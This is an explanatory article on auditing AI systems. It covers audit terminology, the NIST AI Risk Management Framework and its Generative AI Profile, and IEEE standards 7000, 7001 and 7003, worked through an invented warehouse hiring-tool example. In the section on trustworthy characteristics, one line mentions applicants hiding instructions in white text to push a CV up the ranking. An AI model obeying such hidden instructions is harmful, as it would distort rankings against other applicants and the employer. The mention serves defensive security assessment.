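# AI auditing frameworks: what the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and the IEEE standards require, and how to fit them to a specific system

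## What an AI audit is, and what a framework or standard supplies to it

An AI audit is a documented comparison of an AI system, or the organisation behind it, with criteria fixed in advance. The auditor gathers evidence, checks it against each criterion and reports the result. Accountants and aircraft inspectors worked this way long before AI, but AI auditors have fewer settled rules to audit against. Two sources they use are the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, and the standards of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directs US agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence", so newer NIST documents may use either name, though Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that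 the legal definitions have not changed.

### The parts of an audit

*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the general guide to auditing from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for obtaining objective evidence and judging how far the auditee fulfils the criteria. *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary that ISO publishes jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), adds that the requirements must come before the audit, because otherwise the auditor does not know what information to collect.

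Suppose that an employer uses an AI tool to rank applicants for warehouse jobs, and that the tool recommends the top of its list for interview. (The figures that follow are invented.)

The *object* of the audit is version 4 of the tool, with its current settings, as recruiters in one regional office used it from January to June. That description also sets the scope, which in ISO's usage covers places, units, activities and a period of time. The recruiters belong in the scope because applicants' chances depend on whether they follow the tool's ranking blindly or ignore it.

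An *audit criterion* is a statement specific enough for evidence to show whether the system or organisation meets it. "The tool treats applicants fairly" does not qualify. These two statements do:

- The tool recommends women for interview at no less than 80% of the rate at which it recommends men.
- Before a new version goes live, a named manager signs a record of its bias test.

The *evidence* for the recommendation rate is the office's log. Over six months, 600 men and 400 women applied, and the tool recommended 180 of the men (30%) and 84 of the women (21%), a ratio of 0.21/0.30, or 0.70. The evidence for the sign-off is a folder with a signed record for each of the four versions. Most audits have to rely on less than a full log. According to ISO's 2018 edition, auditors normally work from samples because an audit has finite time and resources, and the sampling affects how much confidence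 the conclusions deserve.

A *finding* is the auditor's recorded conclusion on one criterion, with the evidence for it. Here the employer fails on recommendation rates and passes on sign-off. ISO calls these results nonconformity and conformity, or non-compliance and compliance where the criterion comes from a law. The auditor weighs the findings together to reach an overall conclusion. In this case, they point to a weakness in the bias test. The manager signed because version 4 had passed that test, but the test used the vendor's own collection of CVs, not those of people who apply to this office.

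The *report* records all this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for audits of the companies that build the most capable models, recommends that the report include the audit's scope, its conclusions and the reasoning behind them, any recommendations, and the conditions under which the conclusions hold. Those conditions are easy to leave out, but readers need them here because the ratio of 0.70 applies only to version 4 and this pool of applicants, and it may differ for version 5. In the *follow-up*, the auditor repeats the comparison on new logs after the employer has changed the tool.

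### Tests, assurance and certificates

Much of what people call AI auditing is testing. A benchmark, for example, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Its score becomes a finding only when a criterion sets the minimum score and someone has shown that the tasks resemble the work the system will do. Benchmarks also tend to evaluate only the model. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a count in which over 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% targeted the full system.

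Researchers use "assurance" in different ways. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) borrows a distinction from accounting, where an audit checks a firm's statements and assurance also examines how the firm produced them. On this account, an AI audit concentrates on outcomes, mostly happens after deployment and tends to be punitive, while assurance also covers the process, continues throughout the system's life and aims at improvement. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for both. Brundage and colleagues, for example, include governance records and staff interviews in their audits. They use "assurance level" to mean the confidence that a sceptical outsider can place in an audit's conclusions, and they propose four levels. At the lowest, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and at the highest,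 which they consider not yet feasible, the auditor could rule out material deception.

ISO's vocabulary supports the wide sense of "audit", since it lists processes and management systems among the things one can audit. On that reading, assurance differs from an audit in being broader and often repeated over a system's life. It evaluates both results and the processes that produced them, and may include one or more audits.

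Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a product or organisation meets a standard. ISO/IEC use the word only for statements by third parties, and call a supplier's statement about its own product a "declaration". A certificate is not in itself a legal guarantee, and the certifier can suspend or withdraw it. Many audits do not lead to certification. The audit of the ranking tool could not have led to it even with two clean findings, because the employer's two criteria are not a standard.

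### Who audits, and what they examine

An audit of the ranking tool by its own vendor is a first-party audit. If the employer audits the vendor before buying, the audit is second-party, because the employer has a user's interest in the product. A third-party auditor is independent of the provider and has no such interest. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, an audit by an outside consultant is still first-party if the consultant acts on the vendor's behalf and under its control.

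Sources draw the boundaries between first-, second- and third-party audits differently. The ISO/IEC vocabulary gives regulators who enforce consumer protection law as an example of a second party, because they represent users, whereas ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) classes statutory and regulatory audits as third-party. Kim and colleagues count as a third party anyone external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which read literally could include someone from the same organisation. In AI, a third-party audit usually means one by people outside the organisation that builds or uses the system. Even then, a reader can infer little from the label about who chose the criteria, who paid and who could withhold the report. According to Brundage and colleagues, when AI developers give outside assessors access to non-public information, they can substantially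 influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

Insiders can see an AI system's data and code but have a conflict of interest, while outsiders often can check only its public behaviour. Brundage and colleagues propose giving independent auditors deep access under confidentiality terms, with disclosure of financial ties and cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors. They say most third-party assessment now relies on public information and publicly available products.

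Audits also differ in what the auditor examines. A process audit examines how an organisation governs its AI, including who approves releases, what records exist and how staff handle complaints. A behaviour audit, sometimes called a technology-oriented audit, examines what the system does. In the hiring example, the sign-off rule is a process criterion and the recommendation rate is a behaviour criterion, and the employer met one and failed the other.

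A clean process audit is probably weak evidence of good behaviour on its own. Kim and colleagues, who examine both, say they have not shown that better processes cause better outcomes. They assume, as is widely accepted, that design and governance shape what a system does, and they note that a proper test would need long studies across several domains. Behaviour audits are limited too, because they describe only one configuration over one period and can miss faults that lie between a system's parts. Davis and colleagues describe how auditors in aviation, who come from outside the company, look for system-level faults using system-level tests under a recognised standard.

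AI auditing has mostly not reached that point. Davis and colleagues searched for work on audits that cover how a system's parts fit together, not just the model, and kept 58 of 4,259 documents. Nearly two-thirds of the 58 propose a method instead of applying an existing one. Fewer than 5% cite an established standard or certification, and more than half name no auditor role. The review covers English-language publications found by early 2025 and excludes the ISO and IEEE standards themselves, so it is better evidence about research than about what commercial auditors do.

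### Where the criteria come from

An auditor can draw criteria from a voluntary framework, a standard with requirements, or a law.

The AI RMF is a voluntary framework of 72 outcomes, called subcategories, that an organisation might aim for. In *Appendix D*, which lists the framework's design aims, NIST describes a "catalog of outcomes and approaches" and rejects one-size-fits-all requirements. This makes the framework usable almost anywhere, but leaves nothing to certify against. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2010) applied the same reasoning to ISO 26000, a guide to social responsibility, which contains no requirements against which anyone could audit and certify an organisation. Modulos, an AI governance vendor, states that NIST certifies neither organisations nor products, and that any "NIST AI RMF certification" on sale is private training. A vendor is not an ideal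 source for this, but the claim fits NIST's own description of the framework.

Auditors can still use the AI RMF. ISO accepts an organisation's own policies as audit criteria, so an employer can adopt some of NIST's outcomes as policy, word them as checks, and have someone audit against those checks.

A certifier needs a standard that sets requirements. ISO and IEEE documents mark requirements with "shall" and recommendations with "should". The main certifiable AI standard from ISO and IEC is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. IEEE has its own certification programme for products.

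ISO writes the ISO/IEC 42001 standard with IEC but does not certify anyone. A separate certification body audits the organisation and issues the certificate. It follows ISO/IEC 17021-1, which sets general rules for certification bodies, and ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) published to add requirements specific to AI. An accreditation body, usually the national one in the country where the certifier issues the certificate, may check the certifier. Accreditation is optional, and ISO cautions that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable. A buyer should therefore ask who accredited the certifier, if anyone did.

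The buyer should also ask what the certificate covers. According to IEC (2025), certification applies to the management system. The employer in the example could therefore hold a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate while its tool recommended women at 70% of the rate for men. The certificate would be evidence that the employer has procedures for managing such problems, but it would not be evidence about the rate.

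An organisation must meet a law's criteria whether or not it agrees with them. Auditors already use New York City's Local Law 144, on automated hiring tools, as a basis for audits. But a law can still be imprecise. The European Union's AI Act calls for audits of quality management, and Davis and colleagues find that it gives little guidance on where in a system these audits should take place, who should take part or which qualities they should evaluate.

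### What the documents leave open

General documents name a result but give little further detail, and NIST does this deliberately. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of NIST's AI RMF, does not prescribe a risk tolerance, meaning how much risk an organisation is ready to bear. Where no law or sector rule sets one, organisations are to define a reasonable tolerance themselves. NIST also acknowledges that experts have not agreed on robust ways to measure risk and trustworthiness, and warns that measures can be oversimplified or gamed. NIST is now revising this first version of the framework.

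The AI RMF leaves several choices open in the hiring tool audit. One of its outcomes, MEASURE 2.11, is that the organisation evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results. To turn that into the 80% criterion, somebody had to make four choices, each of which can change the finding: to compare groups by sex rather than age or ethnicity, to measure recommendation rates rather than errors, to set the threshold at 80% rather than 90%, and to use the office's log rather than the vendor's test set.

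The choice of metric can change an audit's result. Suppose that 225 of the men and 105 of the women were qualified for the job, and that the tool recommended only qualified applicants. It then recommended 180 of 225 qualified men and 84 of 105 qualified women, which is 80% in both cases. The tool therefore passes a criterion of equal treatment for qualified applicants, although it failed the earlier criterion on the same log. Both metrics are reasonable, but the second depends on who decided which applicants were qualified. If the recruiters' past habits shaped that judgement, the metric could hide the bias that the audit was meant to find.

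So someone must choose the metric, the threshold and the acceptable evidence for each system, and people disagree about who that should be. NIST leaves much of this to the organisation, which knows its system best but also has an interest in a test it can pass. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define metrics and criteria themselves, instead of only validating the ones the company selected.

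## What the NIST AI Risk Management Framework asks for

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 directed NIST to write a framework for AI risk. NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023, according to the framework's home page, *AI Risk Management Framework*. The drafting took 18 months, and NIST says more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government contributed.

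According to the *Executive Summary* (2023), the AI RMF is for organisations in any sector that design, develop, deploy or use AI. In the hiring example, that includes the vendor that built the ranking tool and the employer that uses it.

The framework lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system and four functions (GOVERN, MAP, MEASURE and MANAGE) that describe the work an organisation does to get one. NIST divides the functions into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, most of them a sentence or two long.

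### Seven characteristics of a trustworthy system

For the ranking tool, NIST's seven characteristics would mean roughly the following:

- *Valid and reliable*: the people it ranks highly turn out to be good at warehouse work, and it ranks as well in June as in January.
- *Safe*: it does not endanger anyone. This hardly matters for ranking CVs, but it would if the tool also decided who drives the forklifts.
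- *Secure and resilient*: an applicant cannot reach the top of the list by hiding instructions in white text, and the tool recovers after an attack or a crash.
- *Accountable and transparent*: applicants can find out that software ranked them, and somebody answers for the result.
- *Explainable and interpretable*: a recruiter can find out why one applicant ranks above another, in terms that make sense for the job.
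- *Privacy-enhanced*: it does not expose or infer facts such as an illness.
- *Fair, with harmful bias managed*: it does not put women, or any other group, at an unjustified disadvantage.

These aims can conflict. To check the tool for bias, the employer has to know applicants' sex or ethnicity, but collecting that information reduces their privacy. NIST gives no formula for settling such conflicts. In its view, managers have to make the decision, and measurement gives them a traceable basis for it.

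### The four functions

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) sets out the functions and all 72 subcategories. In outline:

| Function | Categories | Subcategories | What goes in | What should come out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOVERN | 6 | 19 | Laws, the organisation's values and priorities, its risk tolerance | Policies, named roles, training, an inventory of AI systems |
| MAP | 5 | 18 | Knowledge of the system's purpose, users, setting and components | A record of likely harms and benefits, full enough for a first decision on whether to go ahead |
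| MEASURE | 4 | 22 | The risks found under MAP | Documented tests, metrics and results, and a way to track risks over time |
| MANAGE | 4 | 13 | The results of MAP and MEASURE, and the policies from GOVERN | Priorities among the risks, responses to the main ones, plans for monitoring and incidents |

NIST expects most users to put GOVERN in place first, then start on MAP, then move to MEASURE or MANAGE. But it says the actions "do not constitute a checklist", and an organisation may use only some of the subcategories.

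GOVERN mostly concerns the organisation rather than any single system. The organisation should understand, manage and document the legal requirements that apply to its AI (GOVERN 1.1) and have a way to keep an inventory of its AI systems (GOVERN 1.6). Its executives should take responsibility for decisions about AI risk (GOVERN 2.3). An auditor can check much of this from documents and interviews, and could compare the inventory with the company's software purchases to find missing systems. GOVERN 6.2 covers contingency plans for failures in high-risk third-party data or systems, so it matters to any organisation that buys its AI. The employer, for example, would need a plan for ranking applicants if it had to switch off the vendor's tool.

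MAP establishes the context. NIST made it a separate function because people in charge of one part of an AI system's life often cannot see the other parts. The vendor may not know who applies to this regional office, and the employer may not know which CVs the vendor trained the tool on. MAP 1.1 covers the system's purpose, users, setting and relevant laws, along with the assumptions behind them. MAP 1.5 calls for the organisation to determine and document its risk tolerance. MAP 5.1 calls for it to estimate how likely and how large each impact is, using past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders. After completing MAP, the organisation should know enough to make an initial decision on whether to build or deploy the system.

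MEASURE, the largest function, covers test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), NIST's name for the technical checking of an AI system. Under MEASURE 1.1, the organisation selects metrics, starting with the most significant risks, and documents any risks that it will not or cannot measure. This record makes it easier for an auditor to question the gaps. MEASURE 2.5 to 2.11 correspond to the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, and MEASURE 2.12 adds environmental impact.

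Under MEASURE 2.3, an organisation demonstrates that a system performs well in conditions similar to those where it will be deployed. The test on the vendor's own CVs in the hiring example did not do this, so following MEASURE 2.3 would have revealed the employer's mistake.

MEASURE 2.6, on safety, comes closest to setting a pass mark. The organisation has to demonstrate that the system is safe, that it can fail safely, and that the remaining risk does not exceed the tolerance the organisation set for itself under MAP 1.5. An auditor can check whether the system stays within that tolerance, but the AI RMF provides no basis for showing that the tolerance is too high.

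MEASURE 1.3 calls for regular assessments by internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system "and/or independent assessors", so an organisation does not need an outside auditor. However, NIST says that independent review can make testing more effective and reduce conflicts of interest.

Under MANAGE, the organisation acts on the results. For MANAGE 1.1, it decides whether the system achieves its purpose and whether to go ahead with it. NIST points out in its guidance on that subcategory that AI may not be the right solution to a given problem, so one option is not to use it. MANAGE 2.4 covers the means to override or switch off a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use, and who is responsible for doing so. Under MANAGE 4.3, the organisation tells the people affected about incidents and errors.

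MANAGE 1.3 lists four responses to a high-priority risk: mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting it. If the employer finds that the tool recommends women at 70% of the rate for men, it could have the vendor retrain the tool, make the vendor bear the cost of any claims, stop using the tool, or record the gap and keep using the tool. The AI RMF does not forbid the last option, but the law may, and an employer that follows GOVERN 1.1 should know whether it does.

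Many of the 72 subcategories result in written records, which give an auditor plenty to examine. However, a record that someone considered a risk doesn't show that anyone reduced it.

### The Playbook

The subcategories are too short to work from directly, so NIST publishes an online companion, the AI RMF Playbook. For each subcategory, the Playbook gives an explanation, suggested actions, questions that the organisation can answer in its documentation, and further reading. Like the framework, the Playbook is voluntary, and users can use whichever parts suit them.

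In the entry for MEASURE 1.1 in *Measure*, NIST suggests that an organisation define acceptable limits for the system's performance, say what it will do if the system goes outside them, and document how it chose its metrics and which others it considered. Elsewhere in the chapter, NIST suggests splitting results by characteristics such as race, age, gender and ability, and analysing how the people a system serves or affects differ from those its designers had in mind.

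The list of unused metrics may be the most valuable of these to an auditor. An employer could compare recommendation rates among all applicants and again among qualified ones, then report only the comparison its tool passed. If the employer follows NIST's suggestion, the auditor will at least find the failed metric in its records.

These entries are more specific than the subcategories but contain no numbers. NIST tells organisations to define acceptable limits but does not say what those limits should be.

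### The Generative AI Profile

In July 2024 NIST published *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a companion document usually called the Generative AI Profile. A profile applies the AI RMF to a particular setting or technology, in this case to models that produce text, images, audio and other content. NIST describes 12 risks that such models create or make worse:

1. easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
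2. confabulation, also known as hallucination
3. dangerous, violent or hateful content
4. leaks and misuse of personal data
5. environmental impacts
6. harmful bias, and outputs that are too uniform
7. poor interaction between people and AI, such as excessive trust in its output
8. damage to information integrity, including disinformation
9. information security, both attacks that use AI and attacks on it
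10. intellectual property
11. obscene, degrading or abusive content
12. components from other suppliers that nobody can trace or has properly vetted

The rest of the document suggests actions for managing these risks and ties each action to a subcategory. An organisation that gave NIST input on the profile counted over 200 actions.

NIST defines confabulation as "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead users, including output that contradicts material the user supplied. NIST attributes it to the design of language models, which predict the next word from statistical patterns in their training data and so can produce sentences that are likely but false. NIST considers the risk especially important to monitor where AI contributes to consequential decisions.

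Suppose the vendor of the ranking tool adds a feature that summarises each CV, and one summary lists a forklift licence that the applicant's CV never mentions. A recruiter who trusts the summary may interview that applicant instead of someone who has the licence. NIST calls this confabulation and links it to four of the seven characteristics, including validity and reliability, the subject of MEASURE 2.5. The profile's suggested actions for that subcategory include verifying the sources and citations in a system's output, both before deployment and during monitoring, and not judging a system's abilities from narrow or anecdotal tests. An auditor might draw 500 CV summaries at random and compare every statement with the original CV. If 15 summaries contain an invented fact, the error rate is 3%, and the employer again has to decide whether that is acceptable.

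The profile's suggested actions mostly concern governance, tracing where content comes from, testing before deployment, and disclosing incidents, the four topics that the public working group advising NIST concentrated on. NIST limited the profile to risks for which evidence existed at the time and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems.

Parts of NIST's guidance are out of date. NIST wrote in 2024 that, in recent studies, language models gave minimal help with planning a biological attack beyond what a search engine offers. An auditor should not rely on that finding for a late-2026 model. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft practices for evaluating "uplift", meaning how much AI adds to what a person could do without it.

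### What MEASURE 2.11 leaves undecided

MEASURE 2.11 calls for evaluating fairness and bias "as identified in the map function". To apply it, an auditor still needs to know which groups to compare, which metric and threshold to use, what sample to test, and who judges the result.

Because the subcategory refers to MAP, the auditor takes the groups to compare from the organisation's own account of whom the system affects. If that account mentions only men and women, a comparison by sex satisfies the subcategory, even if the tool's problem is with women over 50. Comparing every combination of sex, age and ethnicity would not fully solve this, because many of the resulting groups would be too small to measure.

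*Metric.* The metric depends on what the tool is compared with, as well as on whether it covers all applicants or only qualified ones. In a note to the Generative AI Profile, NIST says that calling something a harm presumes a baseline that it makes worse. For disparities between groups, the right baseline can be hard to establish, so people disagree about when a disparity is a harm. Suppose that before the employer bought the tool, its recruiters had invited women at 60% of the rate for men. The tool's 70% would be an improvement on that baseline but would still fall short of equal treatment.

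The 80% threshold in the employer's criterion matches the four-fifths rule in US federal guidelines on employee selection, which NIST's *Managing Bias in AI* (2022) describes. The rule flags a group whose selection rate is below four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. According to NIST, federal appeals courts are split on whether someone who alleges this kind of discrimination must show both statistical significance (the gap is too large to put down to chance) and practical significance (the gap is large enough to matter).

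*Sample.* Statistical significance depends heavily on how many people the auditor counts. A common test divides the gap between two rates by the variation that chance alone would produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the recommendation rates for men and women, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of male and female applicants, and p is the overall rate. By convention, a z above about 1.96 counts as significant. The first row below uses the office's six-month log, and the other two are invented variations.

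| Applicants | Rate for men | Rate for women | Ratio | Four-fifths rule | z | Significance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 men, 400 women | 30% | 21% | 0.70 | Fail | 3.2 | Fail |
| 150 men, 100 women | 30% | 21% | 0.70 | Fail | 1.6 | Pass |
| 50,000 men, 50,000 women | 30% | 28.5% | 0.95 | Pass | 5.2 | Fail |

With a quarter of the applicants and the same rates, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in nine, so the tool passes the significance test. With 100,000 applicants, the tool easily passes the four-fifths rule but fails the significance test because of a gap of 1.5 percentage points. An employer that can choose both the test and the sample could often find a combination that its tool passes.

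MEASURE 1.3 allows the organisation's own staff to assess the system, provided they were not its front-line developers. The Playbook suggests reviewing whether users and affected communities find the metrics acceptable, but this is only consultation, so an employer still decides whether to use a metric that applicants object to.

NIST warns that some methods of removing bias use demographic information, and that these methods may be in tension with the legal ban on intentional discrimination. For example, an employer that added points to every woman's score might close the gap between women and men but also break the law.

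### Why "AI RMF compliant" has no fixed meaning

An organisation could make all five choices badly and still achieve MEASURE 2.11 as NIST words it. If the employer calculates the ratio of 0.70, files it and changes nothing, it has still evaluated fairness and documented the result. MANAGE covers how the employer responds to the result, and accepting the risk is one option.

A buyer learns little when a vendor calls its product "AI RMF compliant", because NIST's text permits very different uses of the framework. The vendor may have worked through all 72 subcategories with an outside assessor, picked the dozen it already satisfied, or only written some policies under GOVERN and never tested the product.

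Others have tried to fill the gap with their own scoring systems. Saxton's *NIST AI RMF 1.0* (2026) compares the 72 subcategories with a privately written set of controls (specific safeguards or procedures) and reports that the controls meet 47 of them directly and 25 in part. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) matches the same NIST text to a different set of controls and gives each pair a numerical score and a relationship label, such as "subset of" or "intersects with". These mappings can save work for an organisation that already uses one of the control sets. But each relies on its creators' own judgment of what counts as a match, and a high score shows only how well the controls cover NIST's wording, not how any AI system behaves.

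NIST would reply that the openness is deliberate. It wrote the AI RMF for organisations of every size and sector to put into practice "in varying degrees and capacities". The same sentence on fairness has to apply to a hospital that triages patients, a bank that scores loans and a shop that recommends shoes, and no single metric or threshold would suit all three. In the Playbook, NIST writes that what to measure depends on the purpose, audience and needs of the evaluation. If NIST set a number, organisations might also aim for it and stop looking for problems it does not capture.

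This is a good reason for NIST not to set thresholds, but it does not make a bare claim of compliance more informative. A buyer should ask which subcategories the vendor used, how it turned each one into a criterion, and what the results were.

NIST's early concept paper proposed a structure of functions, profiles and "tiers". NIST's cybersecurity framework uses tiers to describe how rigorous an organisation's risk management is. The table of contents of version 1.0 of the AI framework includes functions and profiles but no tiers. Tiers might have given organisations a common scale on which to place themselves, though not a pass mark.

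### The revision

In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise the AI RMF and, according to NIST, to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST states on its website that a revision is in progress and that it will update the Playbook once the framework is done. On 5 December 2026, NIST's list of recent AI news contained no announcement of a new version. Some vendors advertise an "AI RMF 2.0", but NIST's pages show no such document.

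NIST's notice does not name the subcategories that will change. The clearest candidates are MAP 1.2, which calls for demographic diversity among the people who establish a system's context, and part of GOVERN 3, which gives priority to workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. GOVERN 3 also contains a subcategory on who oversees an AI system and in what role, which NIST would probably want to keep, perhaps under another number. MEASURE 2.12 concerns environmental impact but does not mention climate change. MEASURE 2.11 uses none of the listed terms, so NIST could leave it unchanged, but that is a guess. None of the 72 subcategories mentions misinformation. The Generative AI Profile does, but the instruction, as NIST reports it, covers only the AI RMF itself.

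The new version may also be hard to find by name. The framework still has its old title on NIST's *Super intelligence* topic page, but NIST (2026) called its 9 November draft on attacks against machine-learning systems an "SI Report" and numbered it SP 2400-102e2026, whereas the Generative AI Profile is AI 600-1. Until the revision appears, auditors who cite a subcategory should give the version and quote the wording, because "GOVERN 3.2" may mean something else in the next edition.

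## What the IEEE standards require and how IEEE certifies a product

IEEE's standards on AI ethics are narrower than the AI RMF and give more procedural detail. IEEE 7000 explains how to turn values such as fairness into design requirements, IEEE 7001 sets levels of transparency, and IEEE 7003 covers bias. According to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, this work grew out of an IEEE initiative on the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems, launched in 2016. IEEE also runs CertifAIEd, a programme that certifies products against separate criteria.

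Standards bodies often charge for their texts, which makes it harder for outsiders to check what an auditor did. IEEE lets people read its 7000 series for free but restricts access to its detailed certification criteria.

### IEEE 7000: from values to design requirements

IEEE 7000-2021 tells a team how to identify the ethical values that a product affects and build them into the design. ISO and IEC adopted it under a fast-track procedure as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000. If the vendor of the ranking tool had followed it, the work might have gone like this:

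1. *Explore the context.* The team describes how the product will work, who will use it and whom it will affect. Here that means recruiters, applicants and the people already working in the warehouses.
2. *Elicit and rank values.* The team asks these people what matters to them and decides which values take priority. Recruiters may care most about speed, and applicants about fairness and privacy. Legal requirements have to come first.
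3. *Define ethical requirements.* Each priority value becomes something the product must do. Fairness might become a requirement that the tool not mark applicants down for taking parental leave.
4. *Design for the risks.* The team works out what could defeat each requirement and chooses a control. The tool could infer leave from a gap between jobs, so the vendor might remove dates from the CVs and test whether parents still rank lower.

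The team also has to tell users and other stakeholders about the risks and what it has done about them.

The records link each control to a requirement and each requirement to a value, and an auditor can follow these links in either direction. If fairness is on the list of values but no control leads back to it, the auditor can ask whether the vendor forgot about it or decided to do nothing.

Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023), in *AI Watch*, reviewed eight IEEE documents for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre to see whether they could support the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal. They considered compliance with IEEE 7000 straightforward to check, because the standard specifies the necessary evidence in detail. However, the standard does not assess the values a company chooses. As long as it broke no law, a vendor could follow every step, consulting applicants, ranking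 speed above fairness and recording its reasons, and still sell a tool that disadvantages people with unusual careers.

Soler Garrido and colleagues also point out that IEEE 7000 mainly covers the concept and development stages, whereas the AI Act requires risk management throughout a system's life. This gap matters for the ranking tool, whose fault became apparent only once an office was using it. The IEEE 7000 process works best when the designers know where people will use the product, so it suits a hiring tool better than a general-purpose language model.

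### IEEE 7001: levels of transparency

IEEE 7001-2021 sets separate levels of transparency for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses, because these five groups need different information about the same system. With a hiring tool, for example, a recruiter wants to know why one applicant ranks above another, while someone investigating a complaint needs a log of what the tool did months ago.

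Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe a draft of the standard. It defines transparency as passing on information that is honest, bears on the causes of an action or decision, and takes a form that the recipient can understand. Each group has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the most that is achievable). Every level describes a property, and the assessor determines whether the system demonstrably has it. In simplified form, and for robots only, two of the scales are:

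| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the situation around an accident and can play it back |
| 2 | An interactive or simulated version of the manual | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, commands and the robot's actions |
| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | The same log in a standard format, with the robot's high-level decisions |
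| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if …?" | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log as well |

The investigators' levels are cumulative. The users' levels are not, so a designer may provide the interactive guide instead of the manual.

The working group set level 1 at what well-designed products already offered and set the higher levels above normal practice. In 2021, levels 3 and 4 for users depended on methods still being researched. A language model can now produce a fluent answer to either question, but the definition requires honest information about causes. An auditor would need to check the explanation, for example by changing the factor it mentions and seeing whether the decision changes.

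Winfield and colleagues demonstrate the scoring on RoboTED, a fictional robot teddy bear. It has cameras for eyes, recognises faces, and talks to children through an internet-connected chatbot. Its scores are:

| Group | Level reached | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | A manual for parents and an interactive online guide |
| General public | 1 | The bear announces that it is a robot when it wakes up |
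| Safety certifiers | 2 | A certificate under the EU's standard for electric toys, and descriptions of the system and how the maker validated it |
| Accident investigators | 2 | A data log |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | An ethical risk assessment that they can read |

The bear reaches level 2 for investigators only because Winfield and colleagues scored it as if its maker had added an event log. An earlier risk assessment had found that the bear kept no such log, which would have made accidents almost impossible to investigate.

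The risk assessment also identified the risk that a child might become addicted to the bear or come to believe that it cares for them. The manual explains to parents what these risks are and how to reduce them, which counts towards level 1 for users. The bear would reach the same level however addictive it was, because the scale measures only how well people can find out what a product does.

A designer can also use the levels to specify a system before building it. Winfield and colleagues imagine a company that designs a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals. It chooses level 3 for investigators, so the log has to include the robot's high-level decisions. It rejects level 4 because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. The company writes down this reason so that an auditor can check it later. The reason would no longer hold if a new version of the robot did learn.

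Under the draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for any one group. A robot with a user manual and no other transparency measures would qualify, so Winfield and colleagues call a bare statement of compliance misleading. A useful statement gives the level for each of the five groups. The draft does not set the levels that a given product needs, and Winfield and colleagues recommend basing them on an ethical risk assessment.

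More transparency can have drawbacks. Winfield and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people too confident in a model, and note that some of RoboTED's explanations might reveal personal information about the child. Soler Garrido and colleagues, who reviewed a later draft, found words such as "detailed", "appropriate" and "accessible" that assessors could interpret differently, so two assessors might give the same product different levels.

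### IEEE 7003: a record of decisions about bias

IEEE (2025) published IEEE 7003-2024, its standard on algorithmic bias, on 24 January 2025. The standard centres on a "bias profile". A summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Landmark AI framework sets new standard for tackling algorithmic bias* (2025), describes the profile as a record of everything the organisation considers about bias over the system's life, including its risk assessments and attempts to reduce bias.

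The profile also covers intended bias. The IEEE working group that wrote the standard aims to optimise "productive bias" and reduce harmful bias. A ranking tool is meant to prefer some applicants, such as those with a forklift licence. A preference for people without gaps between jobs may look just as reasonable to a programmer, but it disadvantages anyone who took time off to raise children. A good profile would show which preferences the vendor intended and why.

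*Stakeholders.* Early in development, the organisation identifies the people who influence the system and the people it affects. Those who influence the ranking tool might include recruiters whose past decisions the vendor used to train it. The organisation then assesses how bias could harm each group and updates the assessment as the system changes.

*Data.* The organisation checks whether its data represent these groups, especially marginalised ones, well enough, and documents what it included and left out. Soler Garrido and colleagues, who reviewed a draft from January 2022, report that the draft also covers proxies, data that stand in for a protected characteristic. A postcode can be a proxy for ethnicity, and a gap between jobs can be a proxy for sex, so deleting the "sex" field from a CV would not stop the tool from treating women differently.

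The standard includes guidelines on stating the purposes and conditions for which the developers designed and validated an algorithm. If the vendor had stated that it had tested version 4 only on its own collection of CVs, the employer would have had a reason to run a local test first.

*Evaluation over time.* DLA Piper explains that the standard covers "data drift", a change in the data environment, and "concept drift", a change in how inputs relate to outputs. If a university opens near the warehouse and students start to apply, that is data drift. If new lifting equipment means physical strength no longer predicts who does the job well, that is concept drift, even though the same kinds of people apply. Either change could move the ratio between women's and men's recommendation rates, so the employer has to keep measuring it.

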